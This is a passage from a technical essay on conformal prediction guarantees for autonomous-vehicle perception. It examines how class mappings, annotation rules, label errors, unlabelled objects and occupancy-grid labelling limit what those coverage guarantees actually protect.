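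Another approach arranges the classes in a tree, so that an uncertain detector can return "vehicle" instead of a list of six vehicle types. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that returns a single branch of the tree and another that can combine branches, which makes the sets smaller. In a user study for *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), annotators preferred sets that followed a hierarchy. In driving, the benefit depends on how engineers draw the tree. If "pole" and "pedestrian" share only the root, a single-branch method that cannot decide between them has to return every class. A tree that first separates objects that can move from those that cannot would at least keep that distinction for the planner.

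### Acting on the most demanding class

A class set protects a pedestrian only if the planner takes every class in it into account. Suppose the sets contain "pedestrian" for 90 of 100 pedestrians, but "pedestrian" is the most probable class for only 60. A planner that acts on the most probable class treats the other 40 as something else. For 30 of those 40, the set contained "pedestrian", so they count as covered under the guarantee even if the vehicle hits them.

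Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that a cautious decision maker should take the action whose worst result, over all classes in the prediction set, is best. If the decision maker knows only the set and its coverage rate, and α is below 0.5, no other rule has a better worst case over all the data distributions that fit the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action's actual result is at least as good as its worst result over the set.

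They illustrate this with chest X-rays. The table shows how useful each action is for two of their four diagnoses, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For the set {normal, COVID-19}, the rule chooses additional testing. But if the model gives "normal" a probability of 0.7, a doctor who maximised expected usefulness would send the patient home, because taking no action has an expected usefulness of 7.0, compared with 5.2 for testing.

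In the experiment, the policy that maximised expected usefulness took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious policy did so in fewer than 10% at α = 0.02, and its average usefulness was less than 5% lower. These figures depend on the table of values, which the researchers drew up with the help of AI. The test still shows that maximising expected usefulness can mean neglecting serious cases, even when the model's probabilities are calibrated.

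For the cautious policy in this experiment, Kiyani and colleagues also build the sets differently. They choose an action together with the classes for which it works well enough, instead of applying one threshold to the class score. If a car and a truck call for the same driving, the sets need not separate them. The consequences of each action therefore affect which classes are in the set, which the ordinary class score does not allow. The guarantee is still an average over all cases, so at α = 0.05 such a system could fail on every pedestrian in the 95:5 example. They leave guarantees for each label to future work.

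The worst-case rule also makes the planner more cautious when sets are large. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set carries no probabilities. The planner has to be as careful with {pole, pedestrian} when "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.31 as when it has 0.65. If "stroller" has too few calibration examples, it appears in every set, and the planner has to treat every bollard as a possible stroller. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that research on class-conditional methods has concentrated on set size and coverage and has not analysed what the guarantees mean for the losses from decisions.

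Even when an object's class is known, its behavior may depend on what the vehicle does. A pedestrian may wait if the vehicle keeps its speed and cross if it slows down. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) studies this kind of problem with a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. The decision maker again compares the worst outcome in each set.

### Wheelchairs and the nuScenes list

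So far, every object has had a class on the detector's list. The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes, but the dataset's detection challenge uses only ten. The supplement to *nuScenes* shows how the organisers converted one list into the other. They mapped the classes they left out to "void".

| Annotated class | Class in the detection challenge |
|---|---|
| Adult, child, construction worker, police officer | Pedestrian |
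| Bendy bus, rigid bus | Bus |
| Wheelchair, stroller, personal mobility device | Void |
| Animal, debris | Void |
| Ambulance, police vehicle | Void |
| Pushable or pullable object, bicycle rack | Void |

According to the supplement, the organisers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, since a ranking based on a few dozen ambulances would mostly reflect chance, but unfortunately it also excludes the removed classes from calibration. A wheelchair mapped to "void" contributes no score, so it cannot raise a threshold or count as a miss. A detector trained on the ten classes may classify it as a bicycle or a pedestrian, or may return no box. None of these results affects the coverage figure, and the class-conditional guarantees do not cover wheelchairs either.

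The original labels still exist, and *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) presents the broad list of 23 classes as a way for users to study rare ones. Calibration needs far fewer than 10,000 examples, so a class with 2,000 might be large enough for its own threshold. But that count can overstate how much data the class has, because annotators labelled two frames per second. One wheelchair user who stays in view for ten seconds produces 20 annotations that are far from independent.

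Mapping wheelchair users to "pedestrian" would bring them back into the guarantee, but only as part of the average coverage across all pedestrians. Children are already in this position. If they make up less than 10% of the labelled pedestrians, a system with 90% coverage of pedestrians could miss every child.

### Guarantees for unseen classes

Even the full list of 23 classes is incomplete, because a vehicle will eventually meet something that nobody has labelled. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the prediction sets contain only classes from the existing data, the guaranteed coverage falls by the probability that the next object belongs to a new class. With α = 0.1 and a 2% chance of a new class, the guarantee falls from 90% to 88%.

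Their solution adds a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every class not yet seen. The method first tests whether the next object could belong to a new class, using the number of classes that occur exactly once in the data. If many classes have appeared only once, more new ones are probably still to come. The simplest version computes

(number of classes seen once + 1) / (number of labelled objects + 1)

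and leaves out the joker if the result is at or below a limit that the user has set aside for unseen classes.

For example, the user might divide α = 0.1 into 0.09 for known classes and 0.01 for unseen ones. With 999 labelled objects and four classes seen once, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This is below 0.01, so the joker never appears. With 40 such classes, the result is 0.041, and the joker appears in every set. A refined version drops the joker if the object looks clearly more like the common classes than the rare ones.

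Coverage is then at least 90% across all objects, including those of new classes, if the data are exchangeable. But the first case meets this guarantee without covering any objects of new classes, because they are rare enough there to fit within the permitted misses, as the pedestrians did in the 95:5 example. Xie and colleagues do not aim for coverage of each class, and no method can calibrate a threshold for a class without examples of it.

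The joker would not fix the nuScenes mapping either. If engineers delete the void objects from the calibration data but meet them on the road, the calibration data and the road data are no longer exchangeable, and the count of classes seen once is too low. The method also can only classify objects that have been detected. For known but rare classes, engineers could instead put all the void objects into one class called "other" and calibrate a threshold for it. That would give a guarantee for the group as a whole, but if the group is mostly debris, the guarantee might still do little to protect wheelchair users.

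When the set does contain a joker, the planner has to decide how an unknown object might move.

### Whether collision avoidance needs a class

Bansal and colleagues argue that a vehicle should avoid any object in its path, even one that nobody can name, and that it doesn't need a class label to do so. The vehicle needs to know that the object exists, how much space it takes up and how far it could move in the worst case. Their risk-ranked recall therefore ignores the predicted class and assumes that every object can accelerate at 7.5 m/s² in any direction.

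There are good reasons to ignore class labels. A wheelchair user whom the detector calls a bicycle still counts as an obstacle, and so does a mattress on the motorway. There is also no need for a separate threshold for each class, or for enough examples of each class to calibrate one.

The difficulty is that a vehicle would have to drive very slowly. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), it needs 2.2 seconds to stop by their formula. In that time, an object accelerating from rest at 7.5 m/s² could travel 18 m and reach 59 km/h, which is faster than anyone has ever run. If a lamp post could accelerate at that rate, one standing 2 m to the side of the vehicle's path could reach the path in 0.73 seconds. To stop within that time, the vehicle could drive no faster than 4 m/s (14 km/h) on any street with lamp posts.

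Bansal and colleagues used this assumption to sort objects in recorded data, where excessive caution doesn't slow anyone down. They acknowledge that classes matter for many planning tasks. A planner that braked for each of the 952 objects they ranked as a potential risk would be hard to use in traffic.

Knowing an object's class removes only some of this caution. If the object is identified as a pedestrian who could step out at 2 m/s, the same calculation still limits the vehicle to about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. Driving faster requires assuming that most pedestrians will stay on the pavement. Class labels help most clearly with fixed objects, since an object identified as a lamp post needs no allowance for movement.

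This suggests a narrower use for class sets. The planner could treat every object as movable unless its set contains only fixed classes. The dangerous error would then be giving a movable object a set like {pole} or {pole, traffic sign}. Engineers could calibrate for this error with just two labels, "fixed" and "movable". Children, wheelchair users and animals would all count as movable, which provides more examples than any of these classes has alone. The guarantee would still be an average over the movable objects in the data, so coverage could remain poor for wheelchair users.

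Even a measure that ignores predicted classes depends on which objects have labels. Bansal and colleagues counted pedestrians, cycles, vehicles and road signs in their test, so missing a mattress or a fallen branch would not have changed a detector's result.

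## What annotators draw and what they leave out

Even a labeled object can extend beyond its box, because annotators follow written rules about which parts to include. The team that orders the labels usually sets these rules. Kognic, a firm that labels driving data, describes in its *Annotation Instructions* a customer who wants the boxes around cars to leave out the side mirrors. Kognic locks each version of the rules once annotators have worked with it, so customers can later look up which version annotators followed for a label.

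*Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases* (2024), a guide from the labelling firm Segments.ai, lists many questions about drawing bounding boxes, such as whether to include protruding parts and whether to guess the size of a half-hidden object. According to the guide, customers' documents typically define the classes but often contain no rules on these questions.

When a dataset team gives no instruction, the labelling firm's defaults can decide what the box includes. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset recorded by lidars on three vehicles and a roadside unit, published its full instructions to Segments.ai's annotators. The form has one column for the dataset team's answers and another for the defaults that apply if the team gives none. For fixed protruding parts, both columns tell annotators to include side mirrors in the box but not antennas.

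### Mirrors, loads and open doors

Other datasets have different rules. *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (2024) describes difficult traffic scenes such as U-turns and traffic violations. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes camera images with labelled pedestrians and riders.

| Dataset | Inside the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Signals | Side mirrors, riders, goods on trucks | Antennas, vehicles carried on trucks |
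| TUMTraf V2X | Pedestrians' limbs, objects they carry | Side mirrors |
| EuroCity Persons | A person's hidden parts, as estimated | The bicycle or wheelchair a person rides, which has its own box |

In nuScenes, a bicycle's box includes the rider. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) attributes this to driving safety. A margin calibrated on these boxes covers the rider's head and elbows as well as the bicycle. If the rider and bicycle have separate boxes, a guarantee for bicycles covers only the bicycle, and the rider is safe only if the detector also finds the rider.

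The TUMTraf rule for shared loads has a similar gap. If two pedestrians carry a ladder, annotators include it in only one pedestrian's box. If a detector misses that pedestrian but finds the other, it has covered one of the two labels, and the planner has no box around the ladder.

Open car doors are harder to fit into a rule. Mixed Signals requires a vehicle's box to keep the same dimensions throughout a sequence, and Fong and colleagues likewise treat an object's size in nuScenes as constant over time. If the driver of a parked car opens a door a metre into the road, where a cyclist could hit it, an annotator must either leave the door outside the box or make the box a metre too wide in the frames where the door is closed.

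Articulated vehicles need several boxes because one rigid box fits them badly when they turn. *Cityscapes 3D* (2020) gives an articulated bus a box for each movable part, and Mixed Signals has a separate class for trailers. The drawbar between a truck and its trailer may then fall outside both boxes, so the gap may look passable to a small delivery robot.

Written rules can also be inconsistent. The Mixed Signals appendix groups mopeds with motorcycles in one table but with Segways in the annotators' instructions. Annotators are told in one line not to label unclear objects and in another to use an "unsure" category, which is not in the list of categories. These instructions are public, but according to Ma and colleagues, nuScenes and PandaSet are the only established lidar detection datasets to have released their official annotation guidelines, while the others published instructions for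 challenge participants.

### When the body extends beyond the label

Let "body" mean the object's full physical extent, including any parts that the rule leaves out. If a prediction set fails to cover the body, then either it also missed the label, or it covered the label but not the rest. Therefore

P(body not covered) ≤ α + P(label covered, body not covered)

Calibration accounts for the error between the predicted box and the label, but not for parts of the car that extend beyond the label. Suppose the labelled side of a car lies between 0 and 0.333 m outside the predicted side, with every distance in that range equally likely. A margin of 0.30 m then covers the labelled side 90% of the time. If the mirror extends 0.20 m beyond the label, the margin reaches the mirror's tip only when the box error is at most 0.10 m, which happens 30% of the time.

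Lowering α hardly helps. At α = 0.01 the margin grows to 0.33 m, which covers the mirror 39% of the time. Even a margin of 0.333 m, large enough to cover every label, covers the mirror only 40% of the time.

Engineers can correct for a known offset by adding it to the margin. With a margin of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 m, coverage of the body returns to 90%. If the offset varies, they can add a value that it seldom exceeds. If at most 2% of cars have mirrors that extend more than 0.25 m beyond the label, a margin of 0.55 m limits the misses to 10% + 2% = 12%. The wider margin narrows the gap between two parked cars by 0.4 or 0.5 m, but the mirrors occupy most of that space when folded out.

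Enlarging every box works less well for large, rare protrusions. If a labelling rule leaves out crane arms and one arm in a hundred extends 4 m beyond its truck, covering that arm by adding 4 m to every truck's box would block the neighbouring lane. It is better to draw a second box around the protrusion. The patent *LABELING SYSTEM FOR A VEHICLE APPENDAGE* describes a system that uses lidar points to generate one box around a vehicle and another around its appendage, and links the two. The appendage can then have its own calibration scores.

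When the offset between labels and objects' true edges is unknown, engineers can measure the full extent of a random sample of objects and calibrate against those measurements instead of the labels. Nine objects are enough for a finite 90% margin, although 99 would give a much steadier one. The guarantee then applies to the whole object, so engineers don't need to estimate the offset.

Some offsets are safe because they make the margin a little wider than necessary. For example, Mixed Signals lets annotators draw a box slightly larger than the object, as long as it contains all the parts that belong inside.

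### Visible parts and whole objects

When something hides part of an object, annotators can draw a box around the visible part or estimate the whole. Waymo does both in one dataset. According to Waymo's *Perception* page, the camera boxes cover only the visible parts of objects, and annotators produced the lidar and camera labels independently. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, distinguishes the camera boxes from the three-dimensional boxes projected into the image, which include hidden parts.

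The choice can change an estimated distance considerably. The camera from the section on margins has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits 1.5 m above the ground. If a pedestrian stands 20 m away behind a parked car that hides everything below 0.9 m, the feet would be 75 pixels below the horizon, but the visible part ends 30 pixels below it.

| Bottom edge of the box | Pixels below the horizon | Inferred distance |
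|---|---|---|
| Whole pedestrian | 75 | 20 m |
| Visible part | 30 | 50 m |
| Visible part plus an 8-pixel margin | 38 | 39.5 m |

A detector that reproduces the visible-part label perfectly has a score of zero, and the margin more than covers the label. But the flat-road formula still places the pedestrian at almost twice the real distance. Taking depth from lidar or labeling the whole pedestrian avoids this particular error.

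A label of the whole object is partly a guess when part of the object is hidden. EuroCity Persons asked annotators to place the sides of each box to within two pixels, which in this example corresponds to about half a metre of distance. Nobody can check the position of hidden feet that precisely from the same image. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* that when a lidar sensor sees only a fraction of an object, annotators typically enter an expected standard size.

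Standard sizes suit cars better than diggers. Fong and colleagues found that construction vehicles had the most irregular sizes in nuScenes.

A box drawn around only the visible part of an object often contains the side nearest the vehicle, which is the side that matters for stopping behind it. The hidden part matters more when the vehicle turns, overtakes or plans a few seconds ahead. Deng and colleagues compared labelled boxes with outlines drawn around only the lidar points visible inside each box in a single frame. Within 5 m of the vehicle, the mean support distance error was 8.3 cm for the outlines and 5.9 cm for the boxes. At 20 to 40 m, where an object returns fewer points, it was 23.5 cm for the outlines and 13.2 cm for the boxes.

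### Labelled boxes in the wrong place

The same study shows how far labelled boxes generally lie from measured surfaces, using the lidar points from all frames as a proxy for an object's true shape.

| Distance from the vehicle | Mean error, labelled boxes | Mean error, detector's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 0.059 m | 0.107 m |
| 5–10 m | 0.070 m | 0.108 m |
| 10–20 m | 0.094 m | 0.140 m |
| 20–40 m | 0.132 m | 0.207 m |

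At every distance, the labelled boxes have more than half as much error as the detector's boxes. Even a perfect conformal guarantee against these labels would therefore leave an average error of about 6 to 13 cm between the label and the surface. Many of these errors are probably harmless, since a box that sticks out past a car's rounded corner makes the car seem nearer. The averages ignore the error's direction, so they can't be used to tell how many errors make the car seem farther away.

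The measured surface may also leave out the same parts as the labels. Researchers have to decide which points belong to an object, and they commonly take those inside its labelled box. A mirror outside the box would then be missing from the reference shape too.

An average error of a few centimetres can also include much larger errors on fast vehicles. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a turn, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. The label should give the car's position at a fixed reference time, but Justo Miro and colleagues found that annotators had apparently fitted boxes to whichever lidar points they chose, without correcting for when the sensor recorded them. In an example from MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks, the box showed the object's position about 35 milliseconds before the reference time. In another, from the driving dataset Argoverse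 2, the box showed the position about 30 milliseconds after it.

For an oncoming car at 30 m/s, a label that is 35 milliseconds too early places the car 1.05 m too far away. A detector trained on many such labels may learn the same error. If it does, its boxes agree with the labels, so calibration returns a small margin even though the car is about a metre nearer than its label.

Justo Miro and colleagues corrected the boxes by estimating each object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn over the whole recording. They used these estimates to shift every lidar point to the reference time. They then searched for box positions that followed a physically plausible path and fitted closely around as many of the shifted points as possible. The original boxes were misplaced by up to 2.5 m, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. The correction improved their measures of annotation quality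 by more than 17%. It also changed benchmark results by more than the typical improvement from one detector to the next.

This error depends on speed, so adding a fixed distance to the margin corrects it poorly. Parked cars need no extra margin, and adding 2.5 m around each one would make most streets impassable. Engineers can instead correct the labels before calibration or make the added margin proportional to the object's speed. If the timing error is at most 35 milliseconds, adding 3.5 cm for each metre per second of the object's speed is enough.

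The Mixed Signals instructions rank the sensors. If the lidars show a fast object in different positions, annotators fit the box to the roadside unit's points and ignore the rest. This keeps the labels consistent, but the box still shows where the object was when that sensor scanned it.

### Areas and objects without labels

Some parts of a scene have no labels by design. Waymo's lidar data contain "No Label Zones", polygons that mark areas the annotators skipped, such as the opposite side of a highway. The dataset marks every lidar point inside these zones. Waymo's evaluation code requires users to state whether each predicted box overlaps a zone, so a detector need not be penalized for finding a real car there. The 2019 paper says that annotators labelled vehicles, pedestrians, signs and cyclists "exhaustively", which can be true only outside these zones.

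Kognic's software has a similar setting, a region of interest outside which it blocks annotation. This can be sensible, because cars behind a central barrier rarely matter and labelling them costs money. But a car that crosses the barrier or drives the wrong way comes from the area that the calibration data leave out.

Other rules exclude objects that the lidar hardly registers. Fong and colleagues explain that nuScenes discards boxes without lidar or radar points because they probably mark occluded or distant objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that the benchmark's scoring follows the same principle. Kognic's software removes empty boxes around stationary objects in lidar sequences unless the customer switches this off. The TUMTraf annotators instead labelled every road user visible in the camera images, even those without lidar points.

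Mixed Signals sets a minimum of ten points for objects that the lidars barely pick up. One of its vehicle lidars has 128 beams spread vertically over 45 degrees, about 0.35 degrees apart. If the horizontal spacing is the same, a pedestrian 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about ten points at 48 m. If a parked car hides half of the pedestrian, that distance falls to 34 m. Combining several lidars extends the range, but a person just emerging from behind an obstacle is still the most likely to fall below the minimum.

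The same instructions exclude traffic cones because each box needs a heading and a cone has no front. The dataset team chose not to label such "faceless" objects at all. A guarantee calibrated on these labels would be unaffected if the detector missed every cone around a hole in the road.

Annotators also miss objects by mistake. Scale AI labelled nuScenes and checked the labels in several rounds, using procedures that it did not document. The nuScenes team then watched videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in and still found several missing annotations. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched for such errors automatically. They used existing labels to learn which sizes, speeds and tracks are plausible, then ranked what the labels seem to have missed. They report at least one missing box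 in more than 70% of the validation scenes of a public dataset from Lyft. The share of boxes that are missing is much smaller, because each scene has many frames and many objects.

Labels can also mark objects that do not exist. Ma and colleagues found many "ghost" boxes in PandaSet that matched nothing in the camera images, and relabelled the data they used. Ghosts have little effect on box-level calibration, because a good detector draws no box to match them and unmatched labels are excluded. But if engineers calibrate the confidence threshold against missed objects, each ghost counts as a miss. The threshold then has to be lower, which gives the planner more false alarms.

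### When label errors make the sets wider

Some annotation errors make a guarantee more cautious. Every calibration example has a recorded score, computed with the label, and a true score that a perfect label would have given. Suppose that for every threshold t,

P(recorded score ≤ t) ≤ P(true score ≤ t)

Recorded scores then tend to be larger than true ones, so calibration returns a threshold at least as high as needed, and the prediction sets contain the truth at least as often as promised. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows that common kinds of random label noise satisfy this condition, under assumptions about the noise and the model.

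Suppose a detector's distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.30 m, and annotators add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The recorded errors then have a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.10²), or 0.316 m. With the absolute error as the score, the 90% threshold is 0.52 m, compared with 0.49 m with perfect labels. An interval of ±0.52 m around the detector's estimate contains the true distance 91.7% of the time.

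Random mistakes in class labels have a similar effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 objects are labeled with a randomly chosen wrong class that their prediction sets do not contain. Setting α = 0.1 allows 100 misses, and these objects account for 50 of them. The sets can therefore miss only 50 of the other 950 objects, which gives about 95% coverage on those objects.

The effect of label errors grows quickly at stricter levels. With α = 0.01, the sets can miss only ten of every 1,000 labels. If 20 of those labels are wrong at random, the sets have to include at least ten of the wrong classes, and a set that includes arbitrary wrong classes is nearly useless. Engineers who want a 1% miss rate therefore need a label error rate well below 1%.

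### When they make the sets too small

The condition fails when label errors bring the label closer to the prediction. This can happen when annotators start from boxes a detector has already drawn, a common way to save time. Kognic's software, for example, can use existing annotations as suggestions. If the detector under test also drew the first boxes, every box an annotator accepts unchanged gets a score of 0, however wrong it is.

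Suppose annotators accept 60% of the boxes and redraw the other 40% accurately. The 90th percentile of all the scores is only the 75th percentile of the redrawn ones (60% + 0.75 × 40% = 90%). If the accepted boxes are really no better than the others, the sets cover 75% of the objects instead of 90%. Annotators presumably accept good boxes more often than bad ones, which would reduce the loss of coverage. Using a different detector to draw the first boxes also helps, unless it makes the same mistakes.

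The mirror example also violates the condition. The rule makes every recorded score 0.20 m smaller than the true one, so the errors don't cancel. More calibration data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

A majority vote can make labels look more certain than they are. If three of five annotators label a dark shape by the road "pole" and two label it "pedestrian", the recorded label is "pole" and the two dissenting votes are left out of the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem, with skin conditions on which dermatologists disagree as its main example.

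Suppose five annotators split three to two on 300 of 1,000 objects and agree on the rest, and every prediction set contains only the majority's class. The sets cover 100% of the majority-vote labels, but they cover the class chosen by a randomly selected annotator for only 700 + 0.6 × 300 = 880 of the 1,000 objects, or 88%, which misses a 90% target.

Stutz and colleagues instead draw each calibration label at random from the annotators' opinions. In the example, 40% of the draws would give "pedestrian", and the high scores of those draws raise the threshold. Drawing several labels for each object makes the result depend less on chance, but it lowers the coverage they can prove from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The guarantee concerns the range of the annotators' opinions, so if all five mistake a pedestrian for a pole, no draw gives the right class.

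### Why omissions are not noise

All of these results assume that an object has some label, even a wrong one. An object without a label, such as a wheelchair that nuScenes maps to "void", adds no score, and the consequences depend on which objects lack labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 real objects and annotators have labelled 900 of them. The sets cover 90% of the labelled objects, or 810. If the annotators skipped the other 100 at random, the sets would cover about 90 of those, and overall coverage would still be 90%. If they skipped the 100 hardest objects and the sets cover none of them, coverage is 81%. In general, if a share m of the objects has no label, coverage of all objects can be as low as (1 − m)(1 − α).

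The rules in this section all make the worse case more likely. They exclude objects that are distant, hidden, oddly shaped or in a particular part of the scene, and most of these properties also make an object harder to detect. A detector trained on the same labels also learns to treat such objects as background. Lowering α to 0.01 would raise worst-case coverage in the example only from 81% to 89%.

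Unlabelled objects can also make a detector seem less accurate than it is. If it finds a real pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked, the detection counts as a false alarm. Under a limit on wrong detections, such as the one Patel and Jung used, calibration may then set a stricter threshold, and detections of that pedestrian and others like them may no longer reach the planner.

To find out which case applies, engineers need information that the annotators did not have. They can take a random sample of scenes and label every object in it using later frames, a second sensor or a visit to the site. Later frames are especially useful for hidden pedestrians, because someone who steps out from behind a van was almost certainly behind it half a second earlier. The sample gives an estimate of m and shows how many of the unlabelled objects the sets cover. The sample needs to be fairly large because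 if one object in 200 lacks a label, checking 1,000 objects turns up only about five unlabelled ones.

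## Occupancy grids and centre points

An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes, called voxels, and marks each one as free, occupied or unobserved. It does not need a list of objects, so a crane arm or a mattress can fill voxels even if no annotator has drawn a box around it. Motion predictors, by contrast, often describe a whole bus by the position of its centre. The choice of representation changes which errors a conformal guarantee covers.

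### From lidar sweeps to occupancy labels

Each frame has hundreds of thousands of voxels, too many to label by hand, so software builds the labels from lidar recordings and existing annotations. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) did this for nuScenes and Waymo in six steps.

1. Separate moving objects from the static background. The lidar points inside the box of a car or pedestrian belong to that object.
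2. Add up the points from all frames. Background points keep their place on the map, while an object's points move with its box, so that a driving car does not leave a smear.
3. Give each point in a frame without annotations the most common class among the nearest annotated points.
4. Reconstruct surfaces to fill the remaining holes.
5. Trace the sensors' rays to find out which voxels they observed.
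6. Use labelled camera images to trim objects that came out too large.

A single sweep is too sparse to use alone. Tian and colleagues measured the share of image pixels labelled "vehicle" that had a matching 3D vehicle label. It was 9% with the points from one sweep, 40% with the points from all sweeps, and 91% after they sorted those points into 10 cm voxels.

The grid still depends on boxes through the first two steps. Tian and colleagues note that a running animal may have no box, and its points then blur along its path. *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) describes similar afterimages of moving objects in existing benchmarks. Because of these afterimages, correct predictions of free space count as errors. This wastes part of the miss budget, but the mistake is on the cautious side.

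Missing surfaces are more worrying. *PanoBench* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested labelling methods in the CARLA driving simulator, where the complete shape of everything is known. It compared its own method with imitations of those behind Occ3D and SurroundOcc, another common set of occupancy labels. The table gives the overlap (IoU) between each method's labels and the true shapes.

| Labelling method | All occupied space | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
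|---|---|---|---|
| Occ3D-style | 38.3% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| SurroundOcc-style | 37.5% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| PanoBench | 58.9% | 59.1% | 46.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Occ3D, because the imitation used only the current frame for moving objects. But in a separate test, accumulating the lidar points inside each object's box still gave an IoU of only 12.4%. Lidar records only visible surfaces, and some of the missing volume lies inside the object, where an empty voxel does no harm. But an empty voxel on the far side matters to a vehicle pulling in ahead of a car it has just overtaken.

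PanoBench fills in the unseen parts of objects with three-dimensional shapes that a generative model produces from camera images. If an object has no good image, the software takes a similar shape from a collection and scales it to the annotated box. This makes the labels more complete, but the hidden side of a car is partly a guess, and the car's size still comes from the annotated box.

### Voxel size and thin objects

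The nuScenes version of Occ3D uses voxels 0.4 m wide, which gives 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000, voxels per frame. Halving the width would multiply that number by eight. Tian and colleagues also published 0.05 m labels for Waymo, but ran their prediction experiments at 0.4 m on both datasets.

A voxel usually counts as occupied if any part of a measured surface lies in it. With 40 cm voxels, a pole 10 cm wide becomes a column 40 cm wide, or 80 cm if it straddles two voxels. Gaps shrink for the same reason. A 1 m gap between two obstacles contains one or two completely free voxels, depending on where the grid lines fall, so it appears to be 0.4 or 0.8 m wide. A delivery robot 0.7 m wide might stop in front of the gap or drive through it, depending on that alignment.

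Thin objects can also disappear. Neighbouring lidar beams 0.35 degrees apart are 18 cm apart at 30 m, so a chain across a driveway may fall between them. Even if the lidar hits the chain, the trimming step can remove it. In that step, the software follows a line from the camera until it reaches a voxel whose class matches the image pixel, and marks everything before that voxel as free. If the chain's pixels are labelled as part of the wall behind it, the software marks the chain's voxels as free.

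Tian and colleagues report that trimming raised the average agreement between voxels and image labels from 43.6% to 58.5%. This check also relies on image labels, so deleting the chain would count as an improvement. Calibration against these labels cannot reveal the error either.

Smaller voxels represent the shapes of labelled objects more accurately. In the simulator, Feng and colleagues projected their labels back into the camera images and found that the labels gave the right class for 86.4% of pixels with 0.4 m voxels, 88.8% with 0.2 m and 91.6% with 0.1 m. They attribute the gain to object boundaries and thin structures. These make up few of the pixels in a street scene, so the averages may understate the improvement for poles and railings.

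### Visibility masks

A lidar ray that passes through a voxel shows that the voxel is free, but the lidar gets no signal from behind the first solid surface. If software marked every voxel without a lidar point as free, the space behind a parked van would look empty. *Humanoid-OmniOcc* (2026), a dataset for humanoid robots, therefore labels hidden voxels as unknown.

Benchmarks use a visibility mask to leave unobserved voxels out of the score. Occ3D scores only the voxels that both the lidar and the cameras observed. Along each line from a camera, the first occupied voxel counts as observed and everything behind it counts as unobserved. A model can therefore predict free space behind a van without lowering its score, even if a child is standing there.

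This is fair to the model, since the labels do not record what the hidden voxels contain, but a guarantee calibrated on the scored voxels does not cover the hidden ones. On the road, the planner receives a prediction for every voxel but no mask, because the benchmark computes its masks from the labels. Engineers have to estimate visibility from live sensor data and decide what the planner should assume about the voxels the sensors cannot see.

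Feng and colleagues argue that the usual masks reward models for predicting visible surfaces instead of whole objects. Their benchmark scores an entire object if any part of it was visible in at least one of several recent frames. It therefore counts a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van, but not one who was hidden there in all of those frames. Roads and buildings count only where they are visible. *Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) also uses ray tracing to find hidden voxels so that it can test predictions there.

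The choice of what to score can reverse the ranking of two models. On the KITTI-360 part of PanoBench, GaussianFormer had an IoU of 65.3% under the new mask, while SparseOcc had 33.3%. On a measure that checks only the first occupied voxel along each ray, with a tolerance of 1 m, SparseOcc scored 28.1% and GaussianFormer 21.1%. Feng and colleagues explain that GaussianFormer fills in hidden parts of objects but tends to place occupied voxels in front of the real surface. A planner using its output would therefore get more complete obstacles, but they would tend to appear too close.

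### What a guarantee per voxel leaves open

Suppose a scene has 1,000 occupied voxels and the guarantee allows 5% of them to be missed. Four pedestrians of 12 voxels each fill 48 voxels, so the map can miss all four and stay within the limit of 50. If the scene also contains 16 cars and the map covers all of them, it still misses 20% of the pedestrians and cars combined. Pixel-wise losses allow small lesions to be missed in the same way.

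| Unit | Covered in this scene | Result for a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied voxel | 952 of 1,000 | Target met |
| Road user | 16 of 20 | Only 80% covered |
| Whole scene | No | Counts as one missed scene |

Real street scenes are even more lopsided. In *InfraOcc*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built occupancy labels for fixed roadside sensors at an intersection. Roads, buildings and other static structures filled 97.3% of the occupied voxels, and moving road users only 2.7%. A model allowed to miss 5% of all occupied voxels could miss every moving road user and still stay within that limit.

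Counting by object corrects the weighting but requires a rule for when an object is covered. Requiring only one predicted voxel is too lenient, as it was for lesions, while requiring every voxel penalizes a small gap as much as a missed bus, as the box-wise loss does. For stopping in time, a better rule would require the object's voxels nearest the ego vehicle.

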